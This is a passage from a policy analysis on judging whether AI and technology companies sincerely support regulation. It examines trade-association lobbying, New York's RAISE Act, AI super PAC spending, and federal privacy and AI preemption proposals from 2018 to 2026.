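InfluenceMap's method depends on comparing companies' positions with government proposals and with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. AI has no body whose findings could settle how strict a safety law should be. Even with a good benchmark, the score would measure agreement with a policy, not good faith. A company that found a real defect in a bill and asked for a change that weakened the bill could score −1, the same as a company that invented the defect.

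An observer of AI companies can still adopt the archive, the extra weight on specific positions and one further rule. InfluenceMap uses a government proposal as a benchmark only if companies haven't moved it far from what the government originally intended. Otherwise a company could weaken a bill, endorse the weakened version and get the top score.

### What researchers have measured about AI

The best evidence that companies will endorse AI regulation in some detail comes from Europe. In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public what an AI law should require. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyzes the 505 responses from identifiable organizations located in the EU, 201 of them from companies and business associations. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements,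 including human oversight, record keeping and clear liability rules.

Every group wanted regulation. The estimated average was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for nongovernmental organizations. Technology businesses averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

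But respondents were rating ideas, and a high rating didn't commit them to anything. In June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the actual AI Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. The averages don't show whether their companies had rated the requirements highly in 2020. Finding out would require matching named respondents to their later conduct.

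Research on corporate influence relies mostly on what insiders say. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, none then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and donations and gifts in only four.

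These are counts of opinions, not acts, and most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. That claim matters most for judging endorsements, but they support it with two news reports rather than their interviews. Such findings also age quickly. The count for donations was low, but AI political committees had raised more than $200 million by the summer of 2026.

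Companies that call a law premature often ask for policy based on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evidence companies supply themselves, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues think this suggests that companies leave the formal arguments to their associations.

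The study covered other businesses as well as AI developers, and a citation count is a weak measure of quality. A company may also know things about its own models that nobody has published. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies the comments supported, so their data can't show whether a company that cites little also opposes many policies.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes an indicator of the main developers' positions on particular bills. The indicator reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, but said it would prefer a federal framework. It lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents of SB 1047, and notes that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported that bill.

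The indicator is a convenient starting point, but its categories can mislead. It lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, but its entry on preemption quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global guidelines instead of adding state requirements. Many readers would count that as opposition. The indicator has no entry for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, though Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, had criticized the bill. Google's entry on SB 53 cites only an opposition letter from TechNet, a trade association. If that letter counts against Google, it should count against every other TechNet member too.

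### How associations take positions

Maine state representative Maggie O'Neil, who tried and failed to pass one of the strictest privacy laws in the country, told Pluribus News that the big technology companies seldom contacted legislators themselves and that other organizations lobbied for them. Pluribus News counted at least a dozen technology trade groups active in state capitals. Matthew Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), described the groups' work as "a bit of zone defense." TechNet lobbies in all 50 states for nearly 90 companies.

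Associations differ in how much influence members have over their positions. NetChoice, which often sues to block state technology laws, and Chamber of Progress, which addresses Democrats, both say their members get no vote on positions. Meta says it does not always agree with the groups it belongs to. But two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies could have more control over an association's decisions than small ones. Outsiders can rarely check either claim, because associations don't usually publish who asked for a position.

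Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who has written a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that big corporations can join any number of them as "a sort of insurance policy." This is another reason membership is weak evidence that a company agrees with an association's position. But membership also lets a company benefit from the association's opposition to a bill without opposing the bill under its own name.

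InfluenceMap treats responsibility as a matter of degree, rating each company's tie to an association from 1 to 10. The rating rises if the company has a board seat, if one of its senior executives helps lead the association, or if the association has few members. It falls if the company clearly and publicly disagrees with the association's climate position. This is sensible for comparing hundreds of companies, but a single number may not show whether a company directed a campaign or only paid dues.

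### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, according to the New York State Senate. It required them to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

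Much of the visible opposition to the bill came from industry groups and investors. CCIA and the New York group Tech:NYC opposed it, and CCIA also campaigned against other state AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

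The AI Alliance, a nonprofit that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, told legislators in June that the bill was "unworkable." On 23 November it began running ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth." *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) estimates from Meta's ad archive that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members also include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked nine universities and colleges whether they knew about the ads, and none commented before publication.

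In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterward, and Hochul bargained for a substantial rewrite. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a source close to the talks who said her version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the requirement for detailed safety standards, and the duty to report security incidents. The law she signed on 19 December did require companies to report safety incidents, but it gave them more time than the original bill and reduced the fines.

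The San Francisco Public Press found that New York had weakened the reporting duty by copying 12 lines from California's law. In its view, this turned an early warning system into a way of documenting disasters after they happened.

It is hard to say how much of this the companies caused. The rewrite came during a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. But Hochul signed the law eight days after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). She also had her own reason to match California, since having the same rules in both states makes regulation less fragmented.

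A log of Meta's part in the dispute would contain several gaps:

| Date | Who acted | Channel | Position | Changes requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2024 | Major developers | Private comments on Bores's drafts | Not public | Not public |
| 2025 | Meta | State lobbying filings | None found | None found |
| 2025 | CCIA and Tech:NYC | Lobbying | Opposed | To be filled in from their letters |
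| June 2025 | AI Alliance | Letter to legislators | Opposed | To be filled in from the letter |
| November 2025 | AI Alliance | Advertisements | Opposed | None found |

The Future of Life Institute summarizes this as Meta opposing the bill "through multiple affiliated groups." That may well be true, but nothing in the log so far shows Meta itself taking a position.

### The super PACs

The fight continued after the bill became law. Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, and a super PAC called Leading the Future campaigned to defeat him. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for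 the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future paid for its campaign against Bores through a subsidiary. A search of election filings for only the super PAC's name could therefore miss the spending.

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. When CNBC asked whether it opposed state laws, its co-leader Josh Vlasto pointed out that it supported the RAISE Act. The group did support the final version, but it also spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one.

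The group's support for the law counts somewhat in its favor, because it dropped its objection once the bill changed. But Hochul's changes removed central duties as well as drafting faults, and the group endorsed the result when the alternative might have been the stricter bill the legislature had already passed. Late support of that kind is weak evidence, as in the Medicare case.

The spending against Bores is harder to explain as an objection to the bill, because it continued after the group accepted the law. The group may have expected him to seek stricter rules in Congress, which is an ordinary reason to oppose a candidate. Bores warned that the money would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Two legislators elsewhere, a Vermont Democrat and a Utah Republican, had a similar worry about AI companies' political spending, which they called a "significant escalation" in a joint statement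 quoted in Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

Bores had wealthy supporters too. Brown and colleagues reported that political groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help him, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that runs several political committees and has generally defended state AI laws. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift was only for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

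Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. His supporters had apparently outspent Leading the Future, so his loss is weak evidence about the effect of either side's spending.

### Whose act was it?

The log lists each act under the name of whoever carried it out. An act counts as the company's own only if the company carried it out, paid for that particular act, or knew about it and could have stopped it. Hired lobbyists and executives speaking for the company count as the company. If the company is only a member of the group that acted, or a general donor to it, the researcher asks the company in writing whether it agrees with the group's position. If it agrees, the position counts as its own from that date. If it disagrees publicly, the act does not count against it. If it doesn't answer, the log notes that.

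Membership in an association that opposed a bill isn't enough to count a member as an opponent, or Cornell would count as an opponent of the RAISE Act because it belongs to the AI Alliance. Meta bears more responsibility than Cornell, because it helped to launch the Alliance and belonged to other groups that fought the bill. But its entry should still read "three associations opposed; own position not found" until Meta states its position or someone shows that it directed or specifically paid for the opposition.

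Andreessen Horowitz itself lobbied for a veto. It and Perplexity also gave money to Leading the Future, which was general funding unless they gave it for the campaign against Bores. A gift made after the group named him as a target would be stronger evidence of that purpose than one made before. Brockman's donation was his own, but he is OpenAI's president, so OpenAI should have to say whether it shares the group's position.

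Likewise, Anthropic's gift does not make the spending for Bores Anthropic's own act, so the gift alone is no reason to blame or credit the company for it. The restriction on the gift supports that reading but doesn't settle the question, because money for public education can free other donations for elections. An observer should therefore ask both Anthropic and OpenAI whether they agreed with what the groups did.

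## Checking "Congress should do this": privacy law since 2018

If Congress later takes up a subject that a company told a state legislature to leave to it, observers can check whether the company meant what it said. Consumer privacy has the longest record. Since 2018, companies have been telling states that Congress should write the rules, and Congress has twice worked on a bipartisan bill that seemed to have a chance of passing.

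### The same-content test

To apply the same-content test, an observer checks whether a company backed comparable rules in the legislature it said should act. Suppose a state bill would let people sue companies that sell their location data without permission, and one company objects that privacy is a national matter. Congress then takes up a bill with the same rule. If the company supports it, its objection was to the state legislature acting. If it fights the federal bill because of the lawsuits, it objected to the lawsuits all along, and the observer should judge that objection on its merits.

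A company that wants one national privacy rule can consistently reject a federal bill that leaves state laws in force, because the bill would give it one more law to obey. Objecting to weak preemption therefore doesn't count against a company, but objecting to private lawsuits or to limits on data use does, unless the company had named that condition before the bill appeared. So the observer should write down what each company asked of Congress before looking at how it reacted to any federal bill.

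The companies have a good argument for a national rule. Data crosses state lines, and people in states without a privacy law get no protection from their neighbors' laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that twenty-two states had such laws by June 2026, when Representative Gus Bilirakis complained that Americans' protection "depends entirely on which state they're in." TechNet cites an estimate that the differing state laws could cost $1 trillion over ten years.

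*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) disputes the need for a federal ceiling on state privacy laws. Fitzgerald is deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for strong privacy laws. She points out that federal laws on credit reports, video rentals and drivers' records all let states go further, and no wave of differing state laws followed. But those laws cover narrow subjects, and a law on nearly all personal data gives states much more to disagree about.

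### California in 2018

The federal campaign began with a fight in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, proposed a ballot initiative that would have let Californians see what information large businesses collected about them and tell businesses to stop selling it. It would also have held businesses accountable for data breaches. Facebook, Google, Comcast, Verizon and AT&T each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing it, according to state filings described in *California Privacy Advocates Ask Facebook Why It's Opposing Proposed Ballot Measure* (Sumagaysay, 2018). Mactaggart said he had asked for Facebook's support while drafting the measure.

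The donations became awkward in March, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg told CNN that the question was "What is the right regulation?" rather than whether there should be any. In April Facebook stopped funding opposition to the measure. This was a real change in conduct, but it came at the height of the scandal and did not amount to supporting the measure.

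In June Mactaggart withdrew the initiative in return for a law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the legislature passed and the governor signed on the same day. The companies had reason to prefer this route, because California legislators can amend an ordinary law much more easily than one passed by voters. Amazon opposed even the replacement, according to a Reuters passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Amazon Lobbyists Fighting Against Consumer Privacy Protections*.

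By autumn the large technology companies were calling for a federal privacy law. Schneier (2018), in *Major Tech Companies Finally Endorse Federal Privacy Regulation*, argued that they feared real regulation by the states and expected to get a much weaker national law that would override it. Schneier, a security expert, was guessing at their motives, and there was no major federal bill yet to test this against. The companies' requests are more useful evidence because they can be compared with later bills.

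Abril (2019), in *This Is What Tech Companies Want in Any Federal Data Privacy Legislation*, compared those requests. Google and the Internet Association broadly agreed. They wanted people to be able to see, correct, delete and move their data, and they wanted federal law to preempt state privacy laws. They also asked for flexibility in how companies comply, and Google wanted penalties in proportion to the harm. Apple also supported access and correction, but it went further on collection, saying companies should be pushed to strip identifying details from data or not collect it at all. It also wanted data brokers, which trade in personal information, to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and delete people's data on demand. Apple's list did not include preemption.

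A law that followed Google's list could let a company keep collecting as much as before, provided it explained what it was doing and gave people controls. Apple was asking for less collection. That was probably an easier position for Apple to take than for Google, since Apple earns most of its money from devices and Google earns most of its money from advertising. Even so, after 2019 Apple could hardly reject a federal bill for limiting collection, while Google could reject one for weak preemption without contradicting itself.

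### The state campaigns

While companies asked for a federal privacy law, they kept lobbying in the states. The most detailed evidence concerns Amazon. *The Amazon lobbyists who kill US consumer privacy protections*, a 2021 Reuters investigation by Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra, used the company's confidential documents to report that Amazon had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. In California, it stifled bills on the voice recordings that home devices collect. According to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, Amazon won so many changes to a 2017 law on biometric data, such as face scans, in its home state of Washington that it wrote in one document that the law had "little, if any" effect on its practices.

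Amazon disputed the story, saying that the reporters had relied on early, incomplete drafts of documents and had drawn the wrong conclusions from them. The documents may also overstate Amazon's influence, because lobbyists reporting to their own managers have an incentive to take credit for defeating bills that would have failed anyway. But the documents are still good evidence of what Amazon was trying to do.

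Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was negotiating a federal privacy bill at the time, called the campaign "the classic Big Tech move," Reuters (2021) reported. He meant that companies fight reforms out of public view while claiming to support them. But a company that sincerely wants one national law would also fight state bills, so the campaign alone can't show whether Amazon was sincere. Amazon also wrote a privacy bill for Virginia, which passed it in 2021. That is harder to explain if Amazon thinks states should stay out of privacy, though it could answer that, with Congress doing nothing, it wanted the state laws to be as workable as possible.

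In 2020 Microsoft also promoted privacy bills in Arizona, Hawaii, Illinois and Minnesota, according to The Washington Times (2022), so it was evidently not telling every state to wait for Congress.

The best-known measure of the wider campaign is a 2022 count by The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet. It found 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, in 31 states that were considering privacy laws. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* cites the figure as evidence of a strategy to "flood the zone." The total averages only about 14 per state, or two for each of the seven organizations if all were active in every state. State lobbyists often handle several subjects for a client, and the count doesn't cover what any of them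 asked for.

Color of Change, a civil rights group, argues more convincingly that the industry helped create the patchwork of state laws it complains about. Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov found lobbyists promoting Utah's weaker model in his state while they accepted Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. In that case at least, the lobbyists seem to have wanted a mild law more than a uniform one.

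### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

In 2022 Congress gave the companies a serious chance to support a national privacy law. On 20 July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to send the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) to the full House. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) noted the bill's new compromises on preemption and private lawsuits, the two issues that had blocked earlier attempts.

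The bill would have overridden many state privacy laws but spared some. People could have sued for actual losses or for a court order to stop a violation. The bill would also have limited what companies could collect, a rule known as data minimization. According to Fitzgerald, Maryland later based its own rule on the bill's language. That rule lets companies collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the customer has requested.

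Apple backed the bill early. IAPP's *Apple on board with federal privacy discussion draft* (2022) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote to the leaders of the responsible committees in June offering "strong support" for the draft. The bill's fate was still undecided then, and it contained limits on data collection of the kind Apple had asked for in 2019.

The main technology associations were more guarded. On 14 June TechNet, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) sent a joint letter that supported the effort to create a federal standard but objected to the private right of action. CCIA (2022) said the aim was to let people who had actually been injured seek redress while preventing abusive class actions. On the same day the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) told Congress that the draft was the "most credible" yet, but that its treatment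 of targeted advertising would end the ad-supported internet. Next TV's *Privacy Bill Draft Would End Ad-Supported Internet Model* listed Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among ITI's members. ITI was therefore warning about a draft that Apple's chief executive had just praised. Google's and Meta's views may have differed from ITI's too.

Other business groups were more hostile. The US Chamber of Commerce called the bill "unworkable" in a draft letter and said Congress should reject it, according to Biometric Update's *Shifting differences among businesses on proposed federal data privacy bill*. Business Roundtable (2022), which represents the chief executives of large companies in many industries, instead asked in September for changes before the House voted. It counted 19 categories of exceptions to preemption and wanted the bill to override every state law on consumer data privacy. It also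 objected to a special enforcement role for California's privacy agency.

Those two complaints fit a sincere wish for one national rule. It would have made its other requests even if no state had ever passed a privacy law: looser limits on what companies may use data for, no private lawsuits, and an advisory rather than mandatory section on algorithms. It argued that the limits seemed to cover even routine work such as repairing a product or managing inventory. It also opposed private lawsuits because it feared that hundreds of courts would interpret the law differently. That uniformity argument is reasonable, though courts also interpret laws when public authorities bring the cases.

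### Why the 2022 bill failed

The companies did not clearly cause the bill's failure. The Speaker of the House decides whether a bill gets a floor vote, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, declined to support this one as written, saying it should not override her state's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a potential death knell for the bill. California's privacy agency had written in August to oppose the bill. Mactaggart's organization, Californians for Consumer Privacy, also opposed it. Its *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) called the bill a "Trojan horse" and asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* credits the California officials' campaign with winning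 Pelosi over.

California thought the preemption clause was too strong and the Business Roundtable thought it was too weak, so the sponsors could not have satisfied one without further upsetting the other. Industry lobbying may have weakened support for the bill, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome.

The associations had a second reason to talk about privacy in 2022, because antitrust bills were threatening TechNet's largest member companies. TechNet met with 41 members of Congress that year, and its president argued that voters cared more about privacy than about those bills. NetChoice held a lobbying day with a similar message. Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Congress* quoted Evan Greer of the activist group Fight for the Future, who said the companies were promoting privacy legislation to distract from antitrust. An endorsement can serve that purpose and still be sincere, but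 the possible motive is a reason to give little weight to TechNet's general support for a privacy law and much more to what it said about the two bills.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released a draft of a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). They chaired the two committees responsible for privacy. The draft resembled the 2022 bill in structure and again included a private right of action.

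Microsoft supported the draft American Privacy Rights Act. Its president, Brad Smith, called the bill "a good deal" and backed the sponsors' efforts to pass it. Bracy noted in *Stakeholders react to draft American Privacy Rights Act* that both sponsors represented Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that Microsoft and other large companies were hoping to use the bill to invalidate California's stricter law. That may be true, but a company can pass the same-content test even if it wants federal law to override stricter state laws. Microsoft accepted a federal bill that included private lawsuits and limits on data use, which the industry's associations were resisting.

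Several associations welcomed the draft in April without endorsing it. The sponsors collected favorable reactions on the Senate Commerce Committee's page *What Others Are Saying*, where NetChoice said it was "encouraged" that a national standard was back on the agenda and ITI said it looked forward to reviewing the bill. The page contains no statement from Google, Meta, Amazon or Apple. Since the sponsors included only praise, a company missing from the page may have criticized the bill or said nothing.

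The associations' objections became more specific as the bill moved. On 22 May TechNet (2024) asked members of the responsible subcommittee to oppose the bill unless they changed it substantially. TechNet objected that the bill preserved some state laws, including Washington State's health privacy law and Illinois's biometric data law. It also opposed the private right of action, the FTC's new powers and the limits on collecting and using data. The subcommittee approved the draft anyway. In June a TechNet-led coalition, United for Privacy, told the sponsors that without full preemption the bill would "add to the privacy patchwork," Bloomberg Law's *Trade Groups Urge Congress to Beef Up Federal Data Privacy Power* (2024) reported. The coalition's members included CCIA, NetChoice, SIIA and the Chamber.

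On 20 June the sponsors released a third version, which removed the civil rights and algorithm provisions and gave companies 60 days to fix a violation before someone could sue for damages. SIIA (2024) welcomed both changes. Its main remaining complaints were about advertising, new rules for children's data, and the definitions of sensitive and public data. It no longer listed private lawsuits, which it had objected to in 2022. This suggests that SIIA would accept some form of private lawsuit, although it still did not endorse the bill.

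The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) still opposed the bill. In a letter on 26 June, it and 20 other groups opposed the bill "as drafted," citing more than ten new private causes of action, weak preemption and restrictions on advertising. TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice did not sign the letter. The next day, the committee canceled its vote minutes before the meeting was due to start. The Chamber then said in *APRA Markup Cancelation Is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024) that America needed a law like those of Texas and Virginia.

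Industry had more to do with this failure than with the one in 2022. Axios' *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024) reported that both House leaders and industry had attacked the bill. Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the Republican leadership. Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* reported that many Republicans opposed the private right of action. This was also one of the associations' main complaints, but Republicans have long disliked such lawsuits, so the overlap doesn't prove that lobbyists persuaded them. The bill also lost support among civil rights and privacy groups, which attacked it in its last days, according to The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*. The sponsors had removed provisions that those groups valued without winning over the Chamber.

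### The bill the associations supported

In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, and the associations finally had a comprehensive federal bill they liked. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, describe its broad preemption and its lack of a private right of action, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. On the three disputed points it differs considerably from the earlier bills:

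| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws | Overridden, with 19 categories of exceptions | Overridden, with exceptions such as health privacy | Overridden if they "relate to" the federal law |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Limit on collection | What the requested product or service needs | Similar to ADPPA | What the company's disclosed purposes need |

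The last row matters because a company writes its own disclosures. Under the earlier bills, a flashlight app could not have justified collecting location data by mentioning advertising in its privacy policy. The SECURE Data Act would let the app name advertising as a purpose and collect the data that advertising requires, though it would need consent for sensitive data such as precise location.

More than 50 business groups, including TechNet, CCIA, NetChoice, SIIA, ITI and the Chamber, welcomed the bill in a joint statement, Business Roundtable's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation*. On 3 June, nine technology and telecommunications associations went further in CTA's *Letter of Support of H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* (2026), asking the committee to move quickly to a vote. These associations therefore do not oppose every federal privacy bill.

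Their support shows less about how strict a law they would accept. The earlier numerical example assumed there would be no rules if every bill failed, but in privacy, state laws would remain. Suppose those laws average 5 on the same strictness scale, and Congress offers a ceiling at 3. A company that wants 3 will support it, and so will a company that wants no rules at all, because 3 is closer to 0 than 5 is. A federal ceiling at 6 would distinguish a company willing to accept stricter rules in exchange for uniformity from one that mainly wants weaker rules. ADPPA and APRA came closer to that test, since EPIC judged their rules largely stronger than existing state laws and supported both bills for that reason, despite disliking their preemption clauses.

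EPIC opposes the SECURE Data Act. Fitzgerald told Congress that the bill would set a standard weaker than the weakest state law. California's privacy agency argues that the bill would strip protections from more than 100 million Americans, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). At the June hearing, Democrats attacked the preemption clause, and two Republicans asked pointed questions about consent. No committee vote on the bill was reported in the next few months.

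Congress has since made more progress on children's data. In June, House leaders announced an agreement on a children's internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported that a House subcommittee advanced another bill on 1 September, after changing it from a ban on social media for children to a requirement for parental consent. In late 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

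### Results for each company

The table lists associations separately from their members.

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Supported the draft | None found | None found |
| Microsoft | None found | Supported the draft | None found |
| Google, Meta, Amazon | None found | None found | None found |
| TechNet | Backed the effort, opposed private lawsuits | Opposed unless changed | Supports |
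| CCIA | Backed the effort, opposed private lawsuits | Sought full preemption through a coalition | Supports |
| SIIA | Backed the effort, opposed private lawsuits | Welcomed changes, sought more | Supports |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed | Welcomed |

**Apple** passes the test for 2022. It supported a federal bill with real limits on collection, as its earlier requests implied it should, while its own association was criticizing the bill. It is unclear whether Apple lobbied for a floor vote that autumn, and there is no record that it helped APRA two years later.

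**Microsoft** passes the check for 2024. It supported the sponsors' draft on the day it appeared or soon after, before anyone could know how far the bill would get. A fuller check would include whether Microsoft still supported the bill in June, when its prospects were collapsing and public support would have been more useful.

**Google** asked for a federal law and gave money to defeat California's initiative. Kent Walker, one of its top lawyers, joined some of TechNet's 2022 meetings with members of Congress, so the company took part in promoting federal legislation. But this record doesn't include Google's own position on ADPPA and APRA, the two bills that could have shown whether it would accept strict rules from Congress. ITI's warning about advertising fits Google's commercial interests, which is a reason to ask Google about it but not enough to fail the company.

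**Meta** has the same gap. It matters more here because Zuckerberg's 2019 op-ed asked for a law like the GDPR, which limits the collection and use of data. After that, Meta could not easily object to such limits in principle, and it should be able to say which parts of ADPPA it would have accepted.

**Amazon** has the worst record on state privacy bills, if the Reuters account of its documents is right. There is little evidence for judging its record at the federal level. The Internet Association, whose members included Amazon, called for a federal law on their behalf, but it closed in 2021, before either federal bill appeared.

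The associations are easier to judge. TechNet wants a federal privacy law and supports a bill that suits it. It also opposed a federal bill, partly because the bill allowed private lawsuits and limited data use. Those objections don't depend on whether Congress or a state passes the law. TechNet had been open about its dislike of private lawsuits since at least 2022, so it did not deceive anyone on that point. Still, a state legislator who hears from TechNet that privacy belongs to Congress should ask which federal bill it has in mind. Legislators should ask the Chamber the same question, although it did name Texas and Virginia as its models.

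No major federal bill has combined complete preemption with strict limits on data use. Such a bill would force companies to choose between the uniformity they ask for and the looser rules many seem to prefer. Until Congress offers one, an observer can ask Google, Meta and Amazon in writing whether they would support it, and record any reply or failure to reply.

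## Checking "Congress should do this": AI laws in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their associations also ask Congress for one national standard. Since mid-2025 they have had several federal proposals to react to, which differed from one another much more than the privacy bills did, and one of which would have set no standard.

### Three requests that sound alike

A company that asks for "one national standard" may want a moratorium, a ceiling or a floor. A moratorium stops states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time. Unlike a ceiling or a floor, it doesn't require Congress to add any rules of its own.

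Suppose three states have AI laws at 5 on the strictness scale used earlier, and the other states have none. A moratorium puts every state at 0, and a ceiling at 4 puts every state at 4. Both give a company the same rules everywhere, so a company that holds out for the moratorium wants fewer rules, not just uniform ones.

A floor at 4 would leave three states at 5 and raise the rest to 4. A company that wants uniformity can reject such a floor in good faith. But accepting a floor is good evidence that a company wants federal rules, because it gets little uniformity in exchange.

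The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 included all three:

| Date | Proposal | Federal rules for developers | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium | None | Blocked for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None | Challenged in court |
| March 2026 | White House framework | "Minimally burdensome" | Blocked |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint | Testing, audits, incident reports | Blocked on the same risks once federal rules are in place |
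| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Blocked for three years if they regulate development |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Blocked on three subjects |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block releases | Blocked |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Full text not released | Kept |

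### The moratorium and the executive order

In the first half of 2025, industry advocates pushed for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters in Congress had put it in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had been negotiating a compromise but withdrew and proposed the amendment to remove it. According to *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, an essay critical of the industry, she objected that states had passed laws on privacy, children's safety and deepfakes while Congress had not.

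A company that backed the moratorium was not asking Congress to regulate AI. It could argue that Congress needed time to write a law, but ten years is a long time, and the promise of a later law was not binding. But the essay attributes the campaign to "industry advocates" without naming companies, so an observer can't use it to judge Google or Anthropic.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order added no rules for AI developers. Many leading voices in the industry cheered it, according to the essay, which again gives no names.

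An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution already forbids the state law. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, the privacy group that opposed the SECURE Data Act, argued within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

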